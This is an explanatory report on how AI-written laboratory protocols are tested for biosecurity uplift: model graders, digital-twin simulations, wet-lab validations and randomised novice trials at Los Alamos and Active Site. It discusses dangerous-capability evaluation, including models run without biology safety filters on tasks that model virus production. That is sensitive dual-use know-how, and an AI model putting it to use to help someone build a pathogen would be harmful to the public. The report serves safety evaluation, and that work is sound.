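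The obvious way to validate a model grader is to compare it with experts. In *ChemCrow*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a set of chemistry tools and asked both chemists and a second copy of GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of GPT-4 without tools. The chemists generally preferred the answers from the version with tools, but the model grader couldn't reliably tell them from well-written but clearly wrong answers from the version without. That grader is long out of date, but the comparison shows why a grader needs either the relevant facts or a rubric that contains them.

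Evaluators often compare two model graders instead. Sivakumar and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra to grade all the answers and Claude Opus 5 to regrade those for 20 tasks. The two gave the same score on 81% of criteria, compared with about a third expected from random scoring. They almost never differed by two points, the gap between full credit and none. They also ranked the top five models in the same order.

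But the scores themselves rose when Claude Opus 5 was the grader. The average across all models went from 41% to 47%, and Claude Opus 5's own score went from 55% to 66%, the largest increase of any model. It may have favoured its own style of answer, or its answers may have contained more borderline points that a lenient grader would credit. Only human grades could settle this, and the comparison had none. A model grader may therefore be reliable enough to rank models but not to determine whether one has reached a fixed score.

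Li and colleagues averaged the scores of two model graders and had experts score 30% of the answers as a check. This is better than only comparing models with each other, since models that learned from similar text can share mistakes. But experts in such a check also only read the answers, without testing whether the instructions work.

A clearer test compares a model's verdict with what happens when the instructions run. In one of PRISM's experiments, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan that would have put two sample plates in the same machine at once, and asked it to write the robot commands. When asked to review its work, the model spotted the conflict and moved the first plate, but this blocked a space that the second plate needed. The model fixed that in a second review and declared the protocol ready to run, although the robot would still have tried to put plates into closed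 machines, and some plates faced the wrong way. A simulation would have stopped at these errors.

The model was checking its own work, and a newer or separate model might have caught more. Its reviews found real mistakes in logic that a careful reader could see, but the ones it missed depended on the exact state and position of the equipment.

### Turning sentences into robot commands

Software can catch many errors of this kind. A protocol compiler translates written instructions into commands for laboratory machines. The translation itself is a useful check, because a robot can't carry out an instruction as vague as "add some buffer."

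LabCompiler, the system that Li and colleagues built, first looks for errors in the protocol and tries to repair them. It leaves any ambiguity that the available evidence can't resolve to a human. It then records each operation with its materials and conditions, and breaks the operations into 26 types of standard action, such as transferring a liquid or incubating a sample. For example, an instruction to add dye to every occupied well of a plate becomes 17 separate transfers if 17 wells are occupied. Finally, the system assigns each group of actions to one of 45 types of equipment or to a person, writes the code, and tests it against the equipment's limits and in any available simulator.

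Rewording a protocol changed the list of actions little. The code for 63% of the automated parts passed the checks, compared with about 29% when the same underlying model wrote the code directly. The system chose the same machine or person as the experts in 75% of cases. But code can run without errors and still carry out the wrong experiment. Two model graders gave the code an average of only 54 out of 100 for how faithfully it carried out the intended experiment.

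PRISM relies more on simulation. Its researchers built a digital twin, a virtual copy of their laboratory, and used measurements of the real room to position each virtual robot. The virtual robots receive the same commands as the real ones. If an arm hits something, reaches too far or tries to pick up a plate that isn't there, the simulator stops and sends the model a plain-English description of the problem. The model corrects the protocol and tries again.

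The researchers tested six models from 2025 on a standard procedure for copying DNA. On the first attempt, five left out the step of opening a machine before putting a plate into it, while GPT-5 made no errors. After feedback, some models fixed every instance of the mistake at once, while others fixed only the one the simulator had reported and then failed at the next. All six produced a passing protocol within three attempts.

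One of those protocols was still wrong because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had left out the step that removes the plate's seal before a machine reads the result. The simulator didn't detect the error because the robot can move a sealed plate. A researcher found the omission and told the model, which then fixed it.

### What a simulated success leaves out

*PRISM* does not simulate liquids, chemical reactions or living cells. If a protocol has the robot add the wrong chemical in the right place, the simulation still runs without an error. The researchers therefore have a person review every protocol for scientific errors after it passes the simulation. Catching biological mistakes still depends on someone judging the protocol by reading it.

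Evaluators could make the simulated results more realistic by taking them from actual experiments. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) does this for most of its results, and the strongest model averages less than 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could rule out the alternatives. However, recorded data only cover experiments that somebody has already done. If a model proposes something new, a simulator has to estimate what would happen, and its estimate may be wrong in the same way as the model's.

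Safety testing already includes simulated laboratory work. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design ways to check the result, all in simulation.

A November 2026 test called AI Scientists' Last Exam gives an idea of how much simulated and real results can differ. DeepTech深科技 reports that the organisers connected seven models to automated laboratories and had them run 4,079 real experiments. In one type of task, the models adjusted a mixture of solutions to match a target colour, usually with 12 rounds to do so. The organisers also built digital twins of the laboratories and used real measurements to make them more accurate. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 at optimising experiments in simulation and 16.46 in the real laboratories.

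Measurement noise makes a strict target harder to hit on a real instrument, so bad recipes may not explain the whole difference. On the hardest colour-matching task, none of the 54 real runs reached the target. In other runs, the machine's pipetting drifted partway through, so recipes that had worked earlier stopped working. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round.

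## What happens when scientists run a model's protocol at the bench?

The most direct way to test a protocol is to carry it out. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, did this in a 2025 experiment. They chose a harmless task, joining two pieces of DNA into a ring that bacteria then take up and copy, and started from a commercial method that already worked. They rated a protocol higher the more bacterial colonies it produced.

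In each round, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variants of the joining reaction. Scientists ran them and compared the colony counts with those of the standard method. They then put the best results into the model's next prompt. Apart from clarifying questions, the scientists did not help the model with its ideas. Over five rounds they ran 44 reactions and measured each one once.

Many of the best eight variants showed smaller gains when retested, but the strongest, from the fifth round, did as well as it had the first time.

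GPT-5 also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria, which the scientists tried in a single round. In three independent validation runs, the best joining reaction raised efficiency 2.6-fold, the best way of getting DNA into the cells raised it 36-fold, and the two together raised it 79-fold. The combined effect is closer to the product of the two, about 94-fold, than to the 38-fold or so that adding the gains would give, though OpenAI calls it additive. Most of the improvement came from a simple change in how the scientists handled the cells, not from the more original joining reaction.

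In Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, Miles Wang of OpenAI calls the result a novel improvement but "not a foundational breakthrough in molecular biology". OpenAI doesn't expect the new joining reaction to compete with the standard one for most purposes, because the standard one is simpler and more robust.

### Why the best of 44 readings misleads

Suppose none of the 44 variants was better than the standard method, and each reading had a random error of 30%. The highest of 44 random readings lies, on average, about 2.2 standard deviations above the true value, so the best variant would appear to be about 1.66 times as good as the standard method (1 + 2.2 × 0.3). The best eight would average about 1.4 times the standard method, then fall back to about 1 on a retest.

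OpenAI's chart of the five rounds plots the best reaction found so far, so the line can never go down. Even if none of the variants had any effect, the same 30% error would raise the line from about 1.45 after nine readings to 1.66 after 44. A rising line therefore isn't enough to show that the model was learning from its results.

An error of 30% could not produce a reading of 2.6, but colony counts can be much noisier than that. If a typical error doubled or halved the count, the best of 44 useless variants would usually score more than four times the baseline. OpenAI noticed that many of the high scorers belonged to one family of reactions, which seemed very sensitive to small differences in the cells and in how people handled the DNA. OpenAI describes a "jackpot" pattern, in which one exceptional reading gets the whole family into later rounds. A lucky reading also misdirects the search,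 because the model designs its next variants around it.

Fresh runs help because nobody chose them for their results. Averaging three of them also cuts a 30% error to about 17%. If all eight finalists were no better than the baseline and each had three fresh runs, the best would average about 1.25 times the baseline. Even with errors that double or halve the count, the best would usually average less than twice the baseline. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the 2.6-fold gain and can't explain the 36-fold one.

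Three runs in one laboratory do not show that a protocol will work elsewhere, as researchers at five centres found in the drug-response study by Niepel and colleagues. OpenAI describes the improvements as specific to its set-up.

### Checking why it worked

A repeatable gain can have a different cause from the one the model proposed. GPT-5's joining reaction added two proteins, but it also changed the temperatures and the timing, and either of those changes might have caused the gain. The scientists therefore ran the reaction without one of the proteins and without both, and it did worse each time. OpenAI also reports that either protein alone made the reaction less efficient than the standard method. So the proteins seem to matter, and to work only as a pair, but OpenAI's explanation of what they do to the DNA is still a hypothesis.

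Without a control, a failed design can look like a success. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reports that AI agents connected to laboratory robots found molecules that bind strongly to cancer targets. 张 (2026), in *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes one of the agents' mistakes. The system identified a molecule as better at recognising a muscle protein, but controls showed that the molecule did not really recognise the protein. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

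Models can also leave out a control that the experiment needs. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to design sets of DNA constructs to answer a scientific question. For one task, 38 of the 39 sets submitted had four correctly built constructs, but none included the fifth, a control that would rule out another explanation. The instructions in those 38 sets might well have produced the right DNA, but the experiment would have been inconclusive.

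Researchers sometimes disagree about what a laboratory has made. A 2023 paper reported that the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. The paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*).

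### The same protocol in a robot's hands

OpenAI and Red Queen Bio also had a robot run the standard method and the best variant from the first round. A language model translated the plain-English protocol into movements, and a camera system located the equipment. The variant kept nearly all of its advantage over the standard method, although the robot produced far fewer colonies than people did.

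Whatever reduced the robot's colony count by 90% must have affected both protocols about equally, so it didn't change how they compared. This is some evidence that the variant's advantage didn't depend on one scientist's technique. It is weaker evidence that the written protocol was complete, because the developers had tuned the robot for this kind of cloning and so had supplied much of the know-how in advance.

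### Thousands of mixtures at Ginkgo

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes a much larger experiment. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and asked it to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein in cell extract instead of living cells. In six months the robots tested about 36,000 mixtures. The cheapest made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

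Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, plus positive and negative controls. At first, copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, which was criticised in GPT-5's notes. Ginkgo's staff diluted some of the stock solutions and replaced others that were forming solids, and the typical variation fell to 17%. This noise could be measured only because each mixture had more than one copy, but copies on the same plate would not reveal a fault that affected the whole plate.

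The yield depended heavily on the container. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells of the screening plates, probably because less oxygen reached it there. The 40% saving is relative to a previous record taken from another laboratory's published figures, not from a side-by-side run, so differences between the laboratories may account for some of it. The recipe also didn't work equally well for every protein. When the researchers used one of the best mixtures to make 12 others, six were clearly visible in a standard test and nine were detectable with a more sensitive one.

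It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model. OpenAI says GPT-5 needed three rounds to set the record once it had a computer, a web browser and relevant papers. But Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the cell extract just before those rounds, and the researchers attribute the jump in results to all of these changes together.

The experiment also roughly compared judging a design on paper with running it. In the first three rounds, another model, acting as a senior scientist, scored each design, and the team used the scores to choose which to run. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and results kept improving after the team stopped scoring. Smith and colleagues consider this inconclusive, but there was no obvious sign that higher-scoring designs gave better results.

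They also report that only two of 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well, so no protein formed. This failure rate of under 1% applies to a narrow job. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, and GPT-5 only chose what went into each well. Software also rejected invalid designs before they reached the laboratory, and the team had the model produce twice as many designs as needed because some would not pass.

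### How many protocols fail?

Few studies report how many of a model's protocols failed when someone ran them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published some of the most relevant findings. It asks models for complete protocols, which AI graders score from 0 to 10 against a rubric. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential and is infeasible. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

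AISI then tested "select protocols" in a wet lab and found them feasible. This is better evidence than a rubric score alone, but AISI doesn't explain in the report how it selected the protocols or how many it tried. If it picked the most promising ones, their success is weak evidence that a typical protocol with a score of 5 would work. Someone would also have to run protocols that scored below 5 to find out whether the rubric misses good ones.

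AISI's earlier account of the method shows how much the results depend on the grader. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink asked models how to genetically modify a petunia. The model grader rated 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible. Experts regraded a small sample of the answers that the grader had passed, taken from various models, and lowered the scores of more than 70%. A common reason was that the answer called for a generic type of DNA carrier where the rubric required a named one. Pencharz and colleagues wondered whether naming the carrier made success more likely.

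AISI also found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the practical difference depends on how often the internet-only group succeeded. If 10% of that group had succeeded, about 34% of the group with a model would have, and if 40% had, about 76% would have. These figures are for writing a feasible protocol, not for recovering a virus.

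In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini write code for a pipetting robot to join pieces of DNA. A person gave the model the supplier's instructions, photographs of the robot's work surface and a list of what was in each well. If the code didn't run, the person sent back the exact error message and changed nothing else. All three attempts at the bench produced the right DNA, which the researchers confirmed by sequencing.

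Three successes in three runs don't establish that the method is reliable, because a method that works only 37% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The real runs also went better than the simulated ones, though usually the reverse happens. Liu and colleagues suspect that in simulation the model didn't always check its own code, whereas at the bench a person kept sending errors back to the model until the code ran.

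Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, tested ProtoPilot, a group of AI agents that writes a protocol, turns it into robot code and revises it based on the results. In one experiment, the system tried to make 16 altered versions of two genes, and sequencing confirmed 15. But all 16 went through the same workflow, so the result is better evidence of how reliable one protocol is than of how often ProtoPilot writes a good one.

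ProtoPilot's hardest task was to build longer stretches of DNA from short pieces. The first attempt failed at two steps, preparing the DNA carrier and getting the product into bacteria. The system revised the protocol, and later runs produced the right DNA. Whether this counts as a success depends on the user being able to accept a failed run and tell the system what went wrong.

Jiang and colleagues also tested general-purpose models, but only in software. The models' robot code scored 77 to 86 out of 100 for quality, but at most 35% of any model's programs passed checks on syntax, quantities and compatibility with the machine. The checks caught these failures before any bench work, as protocol compilers do.

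In December 2025, AISI reported that models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA like the one in OpenAI's experiment, but struggled to design one from start to finish, for example putting sequences in the wrong order. The newer BenchBench-Cloning has 50 tasks based on real laboratory notebooks. In each, the model must plan how to make a given plasmid from the available materials. A simulator then carries out the plan, which passes only if it produces the right plasmid and nothing else.

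GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of the time, the best of the eight models. With ten attempts per task, it solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once. Because the simulator applies fixed rules, it may reject a step that would sometimes work in a real laboratory, and it can't detect handling errors. Even so, 27% is far below the three out of three in ABC-Bench, probably because the model there was translating a supplier's tested instructions into code, while the models in BenchBench-Cloning had to plan the whole route themselves.

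### What skilled hands hide

Many of the failed plans in BenchBench-Cloning were largely correct. Sivakumar and colleagues say that a molecular biologist would ordinarily anticipate and prevent the common errors in preparing the materials. If a molecular biologist had carried out those plans, some would probably have worked and might have been recorded as successes for the model.

Scientists often make these repairs without writing them down because they are so routine. The robot protocol in *From Prompts to Protocols* left out zeroing the balance, but this might have caused no trouble for a trained chemist, who does it without thinking. If a petunia protocol names only a generic DNA carrier, a plant biologist would choose one that works. In the A-Lab, when a rack jams or a sample spills at night, a graduate student gets an alert and can try to fix the problem from bed.

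In the Ginkgo experiment, GPT-5 once included so many ingredients in a mixture that it specified a negative amount of water, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The staff ran the experiments at a slightly larger total volume instead. This may be one of the two flawed plates that Smith and colleagues counted, since its wells were also too full. If nobody had reported the change, the plate would have looked like a design that the laboratory could run as written.

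When experts run a protocol, it could look reliable even if it would be almost useless to a beginner. Suppose a protocol has four gaps, any of which would ruin the result if left unfixed. Someone who notices and fixes each gap 95% of the time would succeed in about 81% of attempts, while someone who fixes each gap 30% of the time would succeed in fewer than 1%. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only about 5% of the novices who had a model completed the core series of laboratory tasks.

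Researchers can limit silent repair by restricting what the person at the bench may do. The assistant in ABC-Bench could pass on error messages but could not edit the code. Google's system keeps video and a log of every robot action, so scientists can trace what happened in a run. Using robots also helps because people fill gaps in a protocol out of habit, although the robots' programmers may have filled many of them beforehand.

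If a test is meant to measure what a trained biologist could do with a model's protocol, the biologist should be allowed to correct it. Forbidding corrections would lead testers to underestimate the danger. Testers still have to record what the biologist changed, or nobody can tell how much of the success came from the instructions.

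## What happens when novices follow a model's advice in a laboratory?

Novices can do little to repair a flawed protocol, so laboratory trials with them give a better idea of what the model itself contributes. The two most detailed public trials, with 10 and 153 participants, each compared people who had a model and the internet with people who had only the internet.

### Ten novices at Los Alamos

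The smaller trial took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose researchers described it in December 2025 in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to genetically engineer bacteria to make a harmless protein. The researchers randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet. Everyone received the same task description and materials. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try a second time. Afterwards, the researchers tested the samples for the protein.

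| Result | Model and internet (5 people) | Internet only (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Test confirmed the protein | 3 | 2 |

The group with the model did better in every row, but only by one or two people. Seven people finished within two attempts. If the model had made no difference, at least four of them would have been in the model group half the time by chance. Even if all five people with the model had finished and only two of the others had, a gap that large would come up by chance about 8% of the time.

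Los Alamos National Laboratory's announcement of the work, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), said that the findings show ways AI can uplift novices. The later paper more cautiously calls the results consistent with uplift, but they are also consistent with no uplift. The paper says that measuring uplift would take more participants.

The researchers also helped people who got stuck, for instance by suggesting how to word another prompt. This let the researchers observe the later stages, but it makes the success rates a poor guide to what novices can do alone. It may also have narrowed the gap between the groups, since an expert's hint can partly replace a model's advice.

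A sample this small is more useful for showing where people fail. Eight of the nine failed attempts ended on the second day, and nobody who reached the third day failed it. Two of the seven people who finished, one from each group, passed every daily check, but their samples had no detectable amount of the protein they were trying to make.

The participants also complained that o1's answers were too detailed and that reading them slowed the work. In an earlier version of the study, volunteers could talk to a model and show it their bench on camera, but they found this distracting and mostly went back to text.

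The Los Alamos team concluded that tests of statistical significance don't make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. The team recommended recording in detail how people use the model and what mistakes they make at each stage. Those records are valuable, but they can't show whether the same people would have done as well with a search engine. Such large differences between people are also a reason to recruit more participants.

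### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but about half were studying a biological science, so many knew some biology.

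Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The first group could switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. For the second group, the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Neither group could ask for help by email or chat, or post questions on forums.

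The study had five tasks: micropipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together they model making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used only low-risk materials and a harmless virus. The main result was the share of people who succeeded at all three of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which formed the core sequence of tasks.

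Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to find instructions, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff supervised safety but gave no technical guidance.

The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names, and the team mixed the two groups' samples before measuring them. Participants knew whether they had access to a model.

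### The main result and the five tasks

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. The table shows Active Site's published success rates and the ratios that Hong and colleagues calculated. A ratio above 1 means the group with models did better.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
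| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The interval for the core sequence ranges from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8%.

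Cell culture came closest to a clear effect (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks without correcting for the number of tests. If models had no effect and the tasks were independent, at least one task would still pass the usual 5% threshold almost a fifth of the time.

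A few capable people also had a large effect on the results. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and cloning had completed the core sequence. If success at those two tasks were unrelated, about 2.8% of the group with models and 2.2% of the other group would have completed both. The actual rates were two to three times as high because the same people tended to succeed at both tasks.

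Fourteen people produced the virus with models, and nine did so without them. But only four of the 14 also succeeded at cloning, compared with five of the nine. So the group with models was ahead on the other two core tasks, but not once cloning was counted as well.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

The power of a trial is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference if a difference of a given size really exists. Hong and colleagues planned for a power of 90%. Based on pilot work, they expected 18.8% of people to complete the core sequence with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference.

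The tasks were much harder than expected. The trial's plan assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but the actual rates were only 18% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

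Five people without models finished. About 13 people with models would have had to finish for the difference to be significant under the test that Hong and colleagues used. A study would need more than 400 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The trial makes a very large effect unlikely. The researchers planned it assuming that models would raise the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the actual difference runs from a fall of 9.9 points to a rise of 6.9. So mid-2025 models almost certainly did not enable a large share of novices to finish this sequence in eight weeks. It is still unclear whether they helped a little or not at all.

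The Los Alamos team had recommended tasks that very few people could do without a model, because a model has little room to improve results if most of the control group can finish the task. But the Active Site trial shows that tasks can also be too hard, since a trial where hardly anyone succeeds needs a huge number of participants.

### Combining the five tasks

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis. It allowed for differences in participants' overall ability and used the results of each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance that models help at all with such a task at about 86%.

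If 20% of novices can do a task with the internet, a 1.4-fold increase would mean that 28% could do it with a model, which would be a modest but real benefit.

The same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, even though fewer people with models had completed it (a raw ratio of 0.79). The estimate is higher because the analysis also draws on tasks where the group with models did better. Using those tasks makes sense if models help with most laboratory work to a similar degree, but it could be misleading if they help with cell culture and not with cloning. Hong and colleagues found some evidence of that difference in the conversations, where participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often got incorrect sequences and materials for cloning.

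The researchers had also not originally planned the combined analysis. They ran it because so few people had completed the tasks. Its estimate is a reasonable best guess, but it is weaker evidence than a result of the same size on the main measure would have been.

### What the intermediate steps add

Hong and colleagues divided every task except micropipetting into five to seven steps, 22 in all, to distinguish people who failed because they never worked out which materials to ask for from people who narrowly missed the final target. The steps ran from starting the task, through requesting the right materials, to meeting the final target.

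A larger share of the group with models than of the group without them reached each of the 22 steps except the last step of cloning. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.) This suggests that models helped people get further even where they didn't help more people finish. A person who gets further might succeed with a few more weeks, so a pass-or-fail result could understate how much models would help a patient attacker.

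But 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, and the same people did all the tasks, so an early lead tends to show up again at every later step. If each step were an independent coin flip, a result that lopsided would happen about once in 180,000 trials. Hong and colleagues dealt with the dependence between steps by treating the furthest step each person reached as a single result. They then estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

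Some of the early steps are also weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Starting a task counted as a step, and so did requesting materials, even the wrong ones. In cloning, people with models made their first request sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the other group.

The later steps of cloning are more informative. With models, 22 people made at least one of the two required products to an acceptable standard, and 12 of them went on to finish. Without models, 18 people got that far and 14 finished. These two groups were no longer randomly assigned, so the lower completion rate with models doesn't show that models became harmful near the end. Models may have helped some weaker participants reach a stage they wouldn't have otherwise, and those participants may then have been more likely to fail.

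Intermediate milestones can also be set too high. Before the trial, the researchers set a milestone for each task that was supposed to be easier than full success. In virus production, 10 people with models reached the milestone but 14 achieved full success, so at least four succeeded without reaching the milestone. This is probably because the researchers had lowered the target for full success. They used a lower intermediate mark in their later step-by-step analysis.

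A final success rate also leaves out speed. Half of the group with models had succeeded at cell culture by about day 31, while the internet group took until day 45. People who succeeded with models typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the internet group, and in micropipetting they needed five compared with eight. For an attacker who has limited materials or is trying to avoid notice, fewer attempts might matter as much as a higher chance of eventual success.

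### How the novices used the models

Participants with models sent them 23 prompts a day on average and searched the internet less than the other group. Usage over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to about 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Forty percent never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of cells or equipment might have been an easy way to ask what had gone wrong.

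People who used models more weren't clearly more successful at cell culture, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether use and success were related. Heavy users may also have differed from light users in other ways. For example, some may have asked more questions because they were struggling.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People who liked the models could choose between products from three companies, so videos were not necessarily more useful than all the models together. Still, the result fits the kind of work involved, because keeping samples sterile and judging whether cells look healthy are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading a description. The control group could use these videos too, so the trial measured what models add to a large library of free demonstrations, which is a harder test than comparing models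 with textbooks.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with only the internet became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those who had models became less convinced that the models were helping. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the tasks probably don't explain why their opinions diverged. One possible reason is bad advice from the models, which Rodriguez and colleagues later examined in the participants' conversations.

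A person's general ability mattered about as much as access to a model. In cell culture, having a model multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, while scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning multiplied them by about 1.9. Previous biology experience made almost no difference, perhaps because the researchers had only admitted people with very little of it. Participants took the reasoning test at the end of the trial, so scores are missing for many of those who dropped out.

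### What the trial left out

The trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified the cloning task, and separated the tasks. For example, participants received the starting materials for virus production and didn't have to make them first. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that people who passed the tasks could carry out a whole project on their own.

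These simplifications probably raised the success rate in both groups, but their effect on uplift is harder to guess. The trial left out planning a laboratory and joining the stages together, and a model might be especially useful for these tasks or might give bad advice about them.

Other conditions made the work harder. Participants had 156 hours in total, couldn't study at home, and had to divide their time between tasks that became available on different dates. The team released RNA quantification only in the 23rd session, which left 17 sessions to learn and complete it. Because participants could choose what to work on, a difference between the groups on one task may partly reflect how they spent their time.

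The researchers also changed some of the rules. Most importantly, after the trial had ended, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original target. The small volumes of material they had supplied made the original target unrealistic, so they set a new one based on what their own staff could achieve. They didn't yet know which results came from which group, so they could not have chosen a target to favour one of them. However, the absolute success rates do depend on a judgement made after the trial.

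In an essay for the evaluation group METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, gives further reasons why it may underestimate models. A trial like this measures a model's ability combined with the user's skill at using it, and many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. Other companies can also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Righetti still sees the result as evidence that the risk from mid-2025 models was lower than most experts had inferred from question tests.

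### Waiting for a repeat

The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Active Site has said it will repeat and refine the study, and Righetti wants such trials every six months. However, there appears to be no published repeat with 2026 models, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with newer models as future work.

AISI has run its own studies of how people use models in a wet lab, and says it aims to publish more of the results. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI's internal studies found that novices with a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". This is compatible with Active Site's result. Four of Active Site's novices with models also succeeded at a hard sequence of tasks, but the result looked unimpressive because five people in the control group did the same without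 a model. Without the corresponding figures from AISI, we can't tell how much of its novices' success came from the model.

A repeat of the trial would be easier to plan because researchers now know roughly how many novices succeed with the internet alone (6.6%). Righetti gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. A trial with roughly 100 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting a rise of that size.

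## Was it the instructions or the hands that failed?

Most of the novices in the Active Site trial failed at molecular cloning, whether or not they had a model. A pass-or-fail result doesn't show whether a novice who ended the summer without the right DNA failed because the advice was bad or because they carried it out poorly. The difference matters because a better model could remove the bad advice within months, while novices need practice to improve their technique.

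In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, tried to separate failures caused by poor instructions from those caused by poor technique. They reconstructed participants' timelines from the trial's data, read their conversations with models and checked their laboratory notebooks. They started with a step of the cloning task that takes no manual skill, which was working out which pieces of DNA to join, and how, to make two plasmids. Participants had the sequences of both plasmids and of 17 ready-made pieces. Those sequences contain the answer, so a model that received them should have been able to find it. Anyone who chose wrongly was bound to fail, however good their technique.

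### Materials requested and materials used

Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for cloning. In the trial's original analysis, 56 of them requested the correct ones, but only 12 people made both plasmids. It looked as if the models' advice had been good enough for almost everyone, and 44 people had failed for lack of bench experience.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct. Under this coding, someone who asked for all 17 pieces would have passed. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what any safety evaluation measured and what claims that supports. The original coding measured whether a participant had received the right pieces, which doesn't show that the participant knew which ones to use.

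Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked up which pieces each person had used in their last attempt before they gave up or the trial ended. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination, including the four whom the original analysis had marked as wrong. Another four had the right pieces but joined them by the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded.

| Outcome for the 77 people with models | People |
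|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Made both plasmids | 12 |

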